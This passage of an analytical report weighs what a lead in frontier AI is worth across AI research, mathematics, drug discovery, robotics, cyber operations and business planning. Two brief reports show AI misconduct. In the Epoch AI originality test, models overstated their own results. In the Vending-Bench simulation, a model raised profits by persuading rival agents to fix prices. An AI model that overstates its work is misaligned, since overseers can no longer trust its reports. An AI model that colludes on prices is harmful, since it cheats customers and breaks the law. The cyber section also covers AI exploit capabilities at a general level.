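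The writer Ramez Naam argues that such data should replace forecasts based on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. This is a strong objection to predictions that AI will soon take over whole research projects, but a weaker one to METR's finding, since assistants can speed up a research team without finishing long projects themselves.

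A different measure from OpenAI suggests a much sharper acceleration. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But the earlier rate was very low. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's gains in that period came from later stages of training. The sevenfold figure may mainly reflect a return to pretraining. OpenAI also tested the models on a small dataset, and Ord suspects that the shape of the trend is partly a measurement error.

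### Who has the ideas

AI might do most of the coding while people still decide what to try. When OpenAI asked staff where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from, specialists in safety and the later stages of training credited all of them to people. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones.

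Epoch AI tested originality more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of originality. The test covered only one research problem, so it can't settle how inventive AI is, though the first two models fell far short of the human method.

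AI is getting better at smaller research decisions. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. One OpenAI researcher still felt better than AI at choosing ideas but was not at all confident that this would last.

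If people remain necessary for the best ideas, they will limit how fast AI research can go. OpenAI hopes to remove this limit by building an automated researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's current system can carry out well-defined projects under human direction, but that as of August agents rarely did high-level planning.

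### When acceleration widens a lead

Faster progress makes a six-month lag matter more, but doesn't by itself lengthen the lag. A follower on the same path reaches each breakthrough six months after the leader and then gets the same help from it.

In the faster of the two examples above, the leader starts with algorithms twice as efficient as those of a rival six months behind. Its algorithms double in efficiency ten times in just under three years. The last three doublings come in the final six months, so the leader ends up with algorithms eight times as efficient as those of the rival, which is still six months behind. In the slower example, the same six months eventually give the leader an advantage of only about 20%. Ord's warning that self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely is about a growing difference in capability, as in the faster example. A positive λ in Sytsma's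 model also doesn't require the lag to grow.

The lag itself grows if the follower can't match the leader's pace. If the follower has fewer chips, and each doubling takes it 20% longer than it took the leader, it is about 13 months behind by the end of the ten doublings. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so this may be the most likely way for acceleration to lengthen an American lead over China. It would do little to widen the gaps between American labs with similar amounts of compute.

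Leaks and copying work against a growing lead. If a follower always learns the leader's methods within two months and needs three more to train a model with them, it won't fall much more than five months behind, even if it discovers nothing itself. Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details METR saw could give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Algorithms are easier to copy than data centres, so a lead that rests mainly on algorithms may be fragile, even if AI discovers them quickly.

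A leader whose acceleration ends early also loses much of its advantage. If AI optimises every program it can and progress then stalls until people find a new approach, followers have time to finish the same optimisations. The leader would need to turn its temporary advantage into something more durable before followers catch up.

Public evidence so far suggests that a lab can speed up a great deal without leaving its closest competitor behind. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in a year, yet OpenAI's best model was level with Anthropic's on the ECI in November. This doesn't rule out a hidden lead, because Anthropic may have started further behind and both companies have better unreleased models.

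A lab that earns more from its best model can buy more compute for the next one, so its lead could eventually grow even if every algorithm leaked. Price competition weakens this effect by leaving more of the value with customers. But outside investors still fund much of the labs' spending, and a lab can outspend its rivals for years if investors expect it to win.

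## What a lead is worth in scientific research and robotics

A lead in AI is worth most where thinking is the slowest part of the work. This is nearly true of mathematics, where AI in 2026 settled problems that people had failed to solve for decades, though the results have made almost no money so far. New drugs and capable robots could make far more, but even with the best model, people still have to wait for patients in a trial to get better or worse and for factories to be built.

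### From idea to product

A discovery usually goes through five steps before it makes anyone richer.

| Step | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A better model helps directly | A better model helps if it has good biological data |
| Proof or experiment | A better model helps directly | Laboratories test the drug on cells and animals |
| Validation | Software checks every line of the proof | Hospitals test the drug on patients for years |
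| Product | Engineers have to find a use for the theorem | Regulators approve the drug and factories make it |
| Adoption | Programmers build the method into software | Doctors prescribe the drug and insurers pay for it |

A capable model can take a theorem through the first three steps almost alone. In medicine, it needs a laboratory by the second.

In an example from Infostart's *Mi történik a világgazdasággal, ha a tudományos felfedezés szinte ingyenessé válik?* (2026), problem-solving makes up 70% of a research project's cost and AI makes it 90% cheaper. The whole project then costs 63% less, so the same budget pays for about 2.7 times as many projects. A second model that made problem-solving ten times cheaper again would raise that only to just under 3.3 times. In a field where problem-solving is 20% of the cost, the first model would allow only about 1.2 times as many projects. A better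 model is therefore worth much more if it also picks better projects.

### What AI proved in 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. According to Infostart, an internal model had worked on about 4,000 research problems, and each result took an average of three hours of computing. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. About 42% of the rest included a computer-checkable proof of the main result.

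Three other results from the autumn are much better known. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any set of yes-or-no choices satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the choices. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case time for this grows exponentially with the number of choices. On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. On 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that can be stretched into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but not smoothly.

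The labs supplied proofs for all three in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The work required no laboratory experiments or regulatory approval, so AI capability was enough.

### What the theorems are worth

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that the Riemann proof changes little in practice because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. Anyone could already build on it. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a similar case. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. Proving that no shorter route existed took another 14 months and the equivalent of 85 years of work by one computer, and it did not change the route a driver would follow.

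A proof can also be valuable for its ideas, but the Riemann proof is 17 million lines long and mathematicians are still trying to understand it. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Terence Tao of UCLA as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. That could change as people work through it.

Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis may not help airlines and chip designers, who solve puzzles related to 3-SAT every day, because the hypothesis is about how the solving time grows as puzzles become extremely large. To use invented numbers, suppose the old method takes 2^(0.4n) steps for n choices and the new one takes 2^(100√n). The new method is faster only when n is above 62,500, and at that size both need 2^25,000 steps, more than any computer could ever perform. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia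 Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself writes that its result has no implications for solving such puzzles in practice.

In an interview for The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Russell Impagliazzo, who co-invented the hypothesis, says he expects "no immediate consequences for almost all people". He adds that later improvements might lead to better tools for analysing data, or force people to use stronger encryption. The Poincaré result has no obvious commercial use.

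The direct rewards for mathematical proofs are tiny. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis and hasn't decided whether a proof found with AI qualifies, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter. Pure mathematics sometimes becomes very valuable, as number theory did when it became the basis of modern encryption in the 1970s. But that took a long time, and by then everybody could use the theorems for free.

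### Whether the leader alone could have found them

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an unusually good test of how exclusive such discoveries are. Tamindir reports that an internal OpenAI model produced its refutation on 16 October and that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's core algorithm the same day, without human input, so by the companies' own dates neither was even a day ahead.

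The other results show a similar pattern. OpenAI proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis six weeks before Anthropic proved the full one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Alpöge obtained results similar to OpenAI's on the Poincaré conjecture but chose not to publish them, as 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports, citing *Nature*. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow, in September, while Alpöge and a colleague were working on a rival proof. The pair announced a stronger result in November.

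So a monopoly on this kind of discovery looks unlikely while two labs are level, but a lab six months behind might not have been able to make the same discoveries. Six months before the Riemann proof, the most impressive AI result in mathematics was OpenAI's solution of the Erdős unit distance problem, which Understanding AI calls only "somewhat famous". Open-weight models usually lag by about six months, which in mathematics was recently the gap between those two results.

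Followers don't have to repeat the work, however, because the labs publish it. OpenAI put its refutation on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and said it would not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The work created some value, but OpenAI captured almost none of it apart from publicity.

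A lab could keep a more useful discovery to itself. Ramamohan Paturi, the hypothesis's other inventor, told the same interviewer that publishing a proof doesn't give people equal access to the tools behind it, and asked who will get to use them first. But secrecy wouldn't have protected a discovery that a competitor made on the same day. A patent would have, because the first company to file can keep others out for about 20 years, so a one-day lead can be worth a fortune in medicine even if it can be worth nothing in mathematics.

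### Drug discovery

Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). AI has clearly sped up the early part. The best example is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. This took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 review.

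Testing has taken much longer. Rentosertib entered its first trial in 2021 and began phase III, normally the last stage before approval, in 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) quotes the trial's lead investigator as expecting approval three to four years after that, if all goes well. The whole process would then take about ten years, and a model that had designed the drug in an afternoon would have shortened it by only 18 months.

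The results so far are promising, but the earlier trial had only 71 patients, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. After 12 weeks, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The phase III trial needs 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics to take the drug or a placebo for a year. If AI designed a hundred equally promising drugs, companies would need 32,000 patients to test them in trials of the same size.

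A better model could help more by reducing the number of drugs that fail. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* describes a study by Jayatunga and colleagues that counted how many AI-discovered drugs had passed each phase by 2023. The table compares these counts with the US Food and Drug Administration's figures for all drugs, taken from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

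| Phase | Main question | AI-discovered drugs that passed | All drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Is it safe? | 21 of 24 (88%) | About 70% |
| II | Does it seem to work? | 4 of 10 (40%) | About 33% |
| III | Does it work better than the alternative? | Too few results | 25–30% |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a likely explanation. Phase I trials mostly test the molecule itself, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase II trials test whether acting on the chosen protein helps patients, which AI doesn't yet seem to predict better than people do.

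This matters because predicting phase II results is worth more than predicting phase I results. At the usual rates, about six in every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. Raising the phase I rate to 88% increases that to eight. Doubling the phase II rate instead increases it to nearly 13. A model accurate enough about disease to do this would be a major advance, and a company that had it six months before anyone else could patent the best candidates first.

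The samples are too small to rule much out. With four successes in ten, the true phase II success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Even the phase I advantage is uncertain. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, note that most AI-derived drugs act on well-studied biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

Later evidence is mixed. Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, and Bilodeau reports that Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS failed to get past an early trial. By November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full US approval. The closest is zasocitinib, which is due for a decision in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as AI-discovered, because its discoverers also relied on physics-based simulations.

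For now, clinical trials are scarcer than ideas for new drugs. Hospitals run the trials, and large drug companies usually pay for them. A specialist firm with a good drug candidate can still earn money by selling those companies the rights to it. Insilico's revenue almost quadrupled to $106 million in the first half of 2026, helped by deals with Eli Lilly, Takeda and others. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to make similar deals, or buy a drug company, to capture much of the value of a drug that its model designed.

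### Robots in factories

Most factory robots, such as welding arms, repeat one operation quickly and cheaply. General-purpose robots are meant to move between tasks in buildings designed for people. Manufacturers mostly hope to achieve this with humanoids, which in trials so far can do simple jobs reliably but slowly.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that 15 humanoid robots at ZhaoFeng Mechanical's car-parts factory in China load more than ten kinds of part and succeed over 98% of the time. Each load takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robotic arm. At the humanoids' speed, a 98% success rate means about two failures an hour for each robot. When the robots arrived, they could not hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn.

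BMW's trial in South Carolina tested the endurance of a Figure 02 robot, which loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 1,250 hours of work over 11 months but did the same operation throughout. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that humanoids slow down or stop when a part or its position changes. Since June 2026, Figure's next model has been doing a harder job, sorting mixed parts from large containers into the right order on trolleys (Vedomosti, *Андроиды выходят на смену*, 2026).

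Orders for humanoid robots are growing much faster than the robots' performance. City News Service reports that Chinese shipments should rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, a large Chinese maker, said its Walker S2 was only 30–50% as productive as a person. UBTech aims for 80% by 2027. Most Chinese deployments were still demonstrations or state-funded pilots when Jacobs wrote, and UBTech's chief brand officer suggested that factories buy partly because they fear falling behind competitors.

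According to a study cited by Centrum.cz, a humanoid system costs 2.2–4.9 million Czech koruna, or roughly $100,000 to $230,000, and the price should fall to about $60,000 by 2030. A robot that costs $150,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for five years would cost $7.50 an hour before maintenance and electricity. If it is 40% as productive as a person, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost about $19. At a price of $60,000 and 80% productivity, it would cost under $4.

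That would be a fivefold improvement. A better model could supply at most the twofold gain in productivity, and the rest comes from making robots more cheaply. The result also depends on keeping the robots busy. At the pace of BMW's trial, the $150,000 robot would last only about 6,800 hours, and the same work would cost $55. No manufacturer has publicly shown that humanoids pay for themselves on an assembly line.

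Better models would help robots deal with unfamiliar parts and unexpected problems, but some obstacles are mechanical. The Walker S2 needs a person to change its hands between tasks, and its joints and power supply aren't yet good enough for continuous work. City News Service expects humanoids to need at least eight more years before they can take over jobs such as welding and wiring in car factories. That may be too pessimistic if AI also speeds up engineering.

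### Robots that build robots

Robots could become much more important if they learned to build more robots. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, describes this happening in stages. First, AI tells human workers what to do and manages the companies they work for. The essay estimates that workers become twice as productive, better-run companies triple output and twice as many people do manual work, which together raise physical output about tenfold.

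Next, robots take over the manual work, including mining, construction and making robots. The useful measure is then the doubling time, or how long the robots and their factories take to produce an equal number of new ones. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, add a third and far more speculative stage, in which machines build things atom by atom.

Forethought expects this explosion to start later and go more slowly than an explosion in AI software. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, whereas Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to double. A lab can also copy a new model onto all its computers at once, but it has to build each new robot.

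AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output would double roughly every year if production needed no human labour. The estimate is based on input-output tables, which record what each American industry buys from every other. For example, making robots requires motors, making motors requires copper, and mining copper requires machines. By following these purchases, an economist can work out how much output the economy must reinvest to duplicate its industrial equipment.

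Jones notes that American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years. Over ten years, the difference is enormous:

1.02^10 ≈ 1.2, but 2^10 = 1,024

Under the earlier growth formula for full automation, g = iA − δ, an economy that reinvested everything would grow by 35% a year and double in 2.3 years, given today's 40 cents of annual output per dollar of capital and 5% wear. To double every year, it would need at least $1.05 of annual output per dollar of capital. That is conceivable, because much of today's capital consists of houses, shops and offices that robots don't need, and many factories stand idle at night. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* also argues that a fast-growing economy would build cheap, disposable infrastructure.

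### Construction, materials and energy

New equipment produces nothing until somebody finishes building it. Suppose existing factories make enough equipment each year for output to double yearly, but each new factory takes T years to start working. The growth rate g is then the solution of

g = 0.693 × e^(−gT)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, the continuous growth rate that doubles output in a year.

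| Time before a new factory starts working | Doubling time | Output after ten years of steady growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1,024 times |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 85 times |
| 2 years | 2 years | 32 times |
| 4 years | 2.7 years | 12 times |

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took just under a year from groundbreaking to its first deliveries in 2019, while TSMC's first chip plant in Arizona took more than three. Robots need chips, so the time it takes to build chip plants could set the pace unless existing plants have spare capacity. Robots could work through the night and perhaps build faster than people, but concrete still has to set and governments may require permits. Even twelvefold growth in a decade would be far beyond anything in economic history.

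Raw materials become a problem within a few years. The world makes almost 2 billion tonnes of steel a year, and the ore worth mining today contains a little under 90 billion tonnes of iron. If steel output doubled every year, it would use up that ore in the fifth year. Forethought argues that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier. For iron this is plausible, since the Earth's crust contains far more of it in poorer ores that cheap robots could mine, although these ores take more energy to process.

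Energy is a firmer limit. People use about 20 terawatts on average. If energy use rose in proportion to output, ten doublings of output, roughly a thousandfold increase, would require 20,000 terawatts, about a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Efficiency could improve a great deal, and industry could eventually move into space, but ten yearly doublings in a row on Earth look very unlikely. Five or six are easier to imagine, and would still multiply output by 32 or 64.

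The estimates also assume robots that can do every physical job in the chain, from repairing a mine to installing a transformer. Today's humanoids take more than twice as long as a person to load a car part. The estimates are useful for working out what such robots would lead to, but they are little help in predicting when the robots will arrive.

### Who owns the factories

American labs lead in AI models, but China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could still achieve industrial dominance if another country developed artificial general intelligence first. A country with many factories can build more robots, and each robot it puts to work produces data for training the next ones.

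The value of existing factories depends on how fast they multiply. If China started with eight times as much suitable industrial equipment as the United States, the United States would need a head start of about 105 years to draw level at 2% annual growth, but only three years if equipment doubled every year. At that faster rate, the 12–24 month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would make up for a two- to fourfold disadvantage, and a six-month lead for only a 1.4-fold disadvantage.

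A better model is worth most when robots can already build more robots quickly and rivals can't copy the model for years. Until then, companies that own factories are in a stronger position than AI labs, because they can choose between several AI suppliers, while a lab would have much more trouble replacing a manufacturer like BMW or Foxconn.

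## What a lead is worth in cyber operations and planning

A small lead in AI can be worth much more in a contest than in production, provided that skill decides the contest more than luck, numbers or equipment do. A car maker whose AI model is slightly worse than its competitor's can still sell cars, but the side with the slightly worse model in a war or a lawsuit may end up with nothing, because it has to beat an opponent.

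### How much a small edge matters

Economists often describe contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock made popular. If two sides have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability

a^r / (a^r + b^r)

where r measures how reliably the stronger side wins. When r is 0, the contest is a coin toss. When r is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. The table shows what a 10% edge (a = 1.1, b = 1) is worth in a lawsuit over $10 million.

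| r | Chance of winning | Expected gain from the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | $0.24 million |
| 5 | 62% | $1.2 million |
| 20 | 87% | $3.7 million |

Each side's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two strengths. If both sides rent the same better model, each is back to a 50% chance, and the lab that charged them both benefits most. Labs can therefore charge high prices for the best model in contests even when it creates little value overall.

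In practice, r depends largely on how much luck affects the outcome. A side that wins 52.4% of single rounds will win most of 101 rounds about 68% of the time, and most of 1,001 rounds about 93% of the time. Long contests made up of many small decisions therefore favour the stronger side more than contests decided by one storm or one juror.

The value of r is also high when the first to act takes everything, but a tiny edge can win nearly every time and still not be worth much. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) studied stock traders whose computers race to react to the same price change. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the paper estimated the total prize across the world's stock markets at only about $5 billion a year, less than a third of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

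The formula can fit cyberattacks badly, because an attacker who doesn't care which victim it hits needs to succeed only once. If it has a 1% chance of breaking into any one company, it has a 99% chance of breaking into at least one of 500. So a criminal can do well with a second-rate model, while an intelligence service that wants to get into one well-defended network benefits much more from the best one.

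### What the best models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short, self-contained security problems and on longer attacks against simulated networks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Anthropic's model solved 73% of expert-level problems. No model had solved any expert-level problem before April 2025. The model was also the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

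A newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed a second network, which no earlier model had done. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend.

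The simulated networks are easy targets, however, because no staff or software actively defends them and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The results are good evidence that AI can take over a small, poorly defended network once it has a way in, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same to a bank or a defence ministry.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a software flaw from building an attack that uses it. At building attacks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

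The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use to companies looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

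A rich follower can close part of the gap by spending more on tokens. AISI found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as its standard tests allowed. But a model that lacks the expertise a step requires may never complete it, however much the follower spends.

### Restricted models and the cyber lag

Selected defenders received Mythos Preview first, through Project Glasswing, and found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building attacks.

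Restricting a model keeps it from customers but doesn't stop competitors from building their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol soon beat Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on AISI's simulated network, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Open-weight developers took longer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. Defenders therefore had Mythos Preview for about 20 weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

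Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark of attacks on browser software, and Mythos Preview in 56. GLM-5.3 did worse on Epoch AI's broader cyber index. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reported a lag of six to seven months, which puts GLM-5.3 at the level of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

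The gap looks larger still on long operations. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage scenarios, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Leading closed models had completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate tests, which may not have been equally hard. When Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws in public code, the model relied on code it remembered in about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, so it might do worse on unfamiliar software.

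*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier comparison by AISI, shows the same pattern. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was four months behind the frontier on short problems but almost seven months behind on simulated networks. Followers are therefore further behind at the sustained operations a state would need against a difficult target than at single, well-defined steps. This makes Tom Uren's June article *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* premature. GLM-5.2 was then the best open-weight model for cyber work, and both AISI and CAISI compared it with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview.

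The contest formula gives a rough idea of what such a lag could mean. If a side's strength doubled every 4.7 months, a lead of six and a half months would make it 2.6 times as strong as its opponent. That side would win 72% of the time when r is 1, and 99% of the time when r is 5. But AISI's doubling time applies to the length of tasks in undefended settings, and nobody knows how closely task length tracks strength against a live opponent.

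### Finding flaws and fixing them

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Defenders have some advantages, since they know their own systems and one fix can protect every user of a program. If they get the best model first and act quickly, an attacker who gets it six months later may find the easiest flaws already fixed.

They also have to get the fix to users, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this in six successive versions of the Firefox browser. For each version, the model turned published fixes into a working attack before users had received the update. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing, after more than $100,000 of research spending on the whole project. A similar effort against Google's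 Chrome failed.

Both browsers now release updates every week. If a developer publishes a fix just after one update, an attacker who needs two days to develop an exploit has five days to use it before the next update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, which would remove most of that time without requiring a better model.

In October 2026, two groups of researchers used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. They warned its maintainers, but details leaked before the fix was ready, according to Sundararajan's *Black October*. Although the defenders had found the flaws first, they had to race to fix them. Volunteers did much of the repair work, and the first fix didn't cover older versions of PHP. The internet company Cloudflare saw attempted attacks rise from thousands to millions.

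Attackers were also using AI on a large scale. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of "Hackpocalypse"* cites reports of a criminal whose AI agents broke into more than 100 companies. In the same month, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in a single update, and Google researchers found that the monthly number of disclosed flaws had doubled during the year. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) interprets the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. That may be right for large software companies, which can release fixes quickly, but it is less reassuring for a hospital or small business that can't shut down its old equipment to update it.

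Faster discovery also shortens the time a government can exploit a secret flaw. Suppose a government has found 100 flaws unknown to others, and others find and fix a fifth of the remaining ones each month. After six months, it has about 26 left. If an operation depends on three particular flaws, the chance that all three still work by then is about 2%. A government with a lead in AI could keep finding new flaws to replace the old ones, but only while it stayed ahead.

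### When months could be decisive

A cyber lead of a few months is most dangerous if the leader saves its attacks for one moment and is ready to exploit the confusion by other means. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military relied on. The attack badly disrupted communications at the start of the war. Ukraine found replacements, including Starlink terminals, and Russian ground forces failed to take Kyiv.

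A much stronger attacker might disable power, payments and military networks at once, and keep breaking them as engineers repaired them. If its army could win within days, even a short outage might decide the war. Against a country with nuclear weapons, the attacker would also have to be sure of stopping every launch, which is far harder than causing a blackout. It is therefore difficult to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead that rivals can no longer resist, from cyber operations alone.

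Secrecy makes smaller attacks harder to deter. As Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, a threat to retaliate works poorly when the victim can't tell who attacked it. A country with a lead in AI could spend months sabotaging a rival's laboratories or slowing its AI training without provoking a war. It would gain less than it would from a sudden blow, but take much less risk.

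### Logistics

A lead is less clearly valuable in planning. In logistics, where the aim is to move goods or schedule machines cheaply, ordinary software often finds plans that are already close to the best possible. Google said in 2025 that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found a better way to assign jobs in the company's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. That is worth a lot of money to Google, but even a perfect planner couldn't make many more gains of that size, because machines can't be more than fully used.

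Logistics is also mostly production. A shop whose deliveries cost 1% more than a competitor's earns slightly less and stays in business. The exception is a crisis in which everyone wants the same scarce thing, such as ships after the closure of a canal. The company that first works out what is happening can then book the last ships, and a lead of a few hours may be enough.

### Business strategy

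Running a company requires a long series of decisions with delayed results, and early AI agents were unreliable at this. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs gave models $500 to run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices over many weeks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than the $500 it started with. In bad runs, the model often made a small error early on, such as assuming that an order had arrived, and never recovered.

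Newer models have improved a lot. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a more realistic version that also began with $500 and ran for a simulated year. When Andon Labs also had models run competing machines in the same place, Opus 4.6 raised its profits by persuading its rivals to fix prices. Real companies would risk prosecution for that, so the simulation probably makes the strategy look better than it is.

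Competitors can usually see a company's best ideas once it acts on them, and they can copy a lower price the same afternoon and a product within months. Results also take so long, and depend on so many other things, that the better strategist often loses, which means r is low. A better model should be worth more in work that a business repeats thousands of times, such as setting prices or bidding for advertisements, because small gains accumulate and luck averages out.

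Companies also have knowledge that outside models lack, such as which manager is about to resign, and AI may be slow to acquire it. According to Mantell and Stewart, results from Epoch AI's EBR-bench, which has models play a complex board game, suggest that models struggle to learn from experience. A model that plans very well from its instructions but learns little in its first month at work would do worse than a weaker planner that retains what it learns.

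### What nobody can know

Forecasting contests measure how well models deal with missing information. They often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a group of unusually accurate human forecasters scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, while the best AI model scored 0.101. On the institute's trend line, models would match those forecasters in about November 2026.

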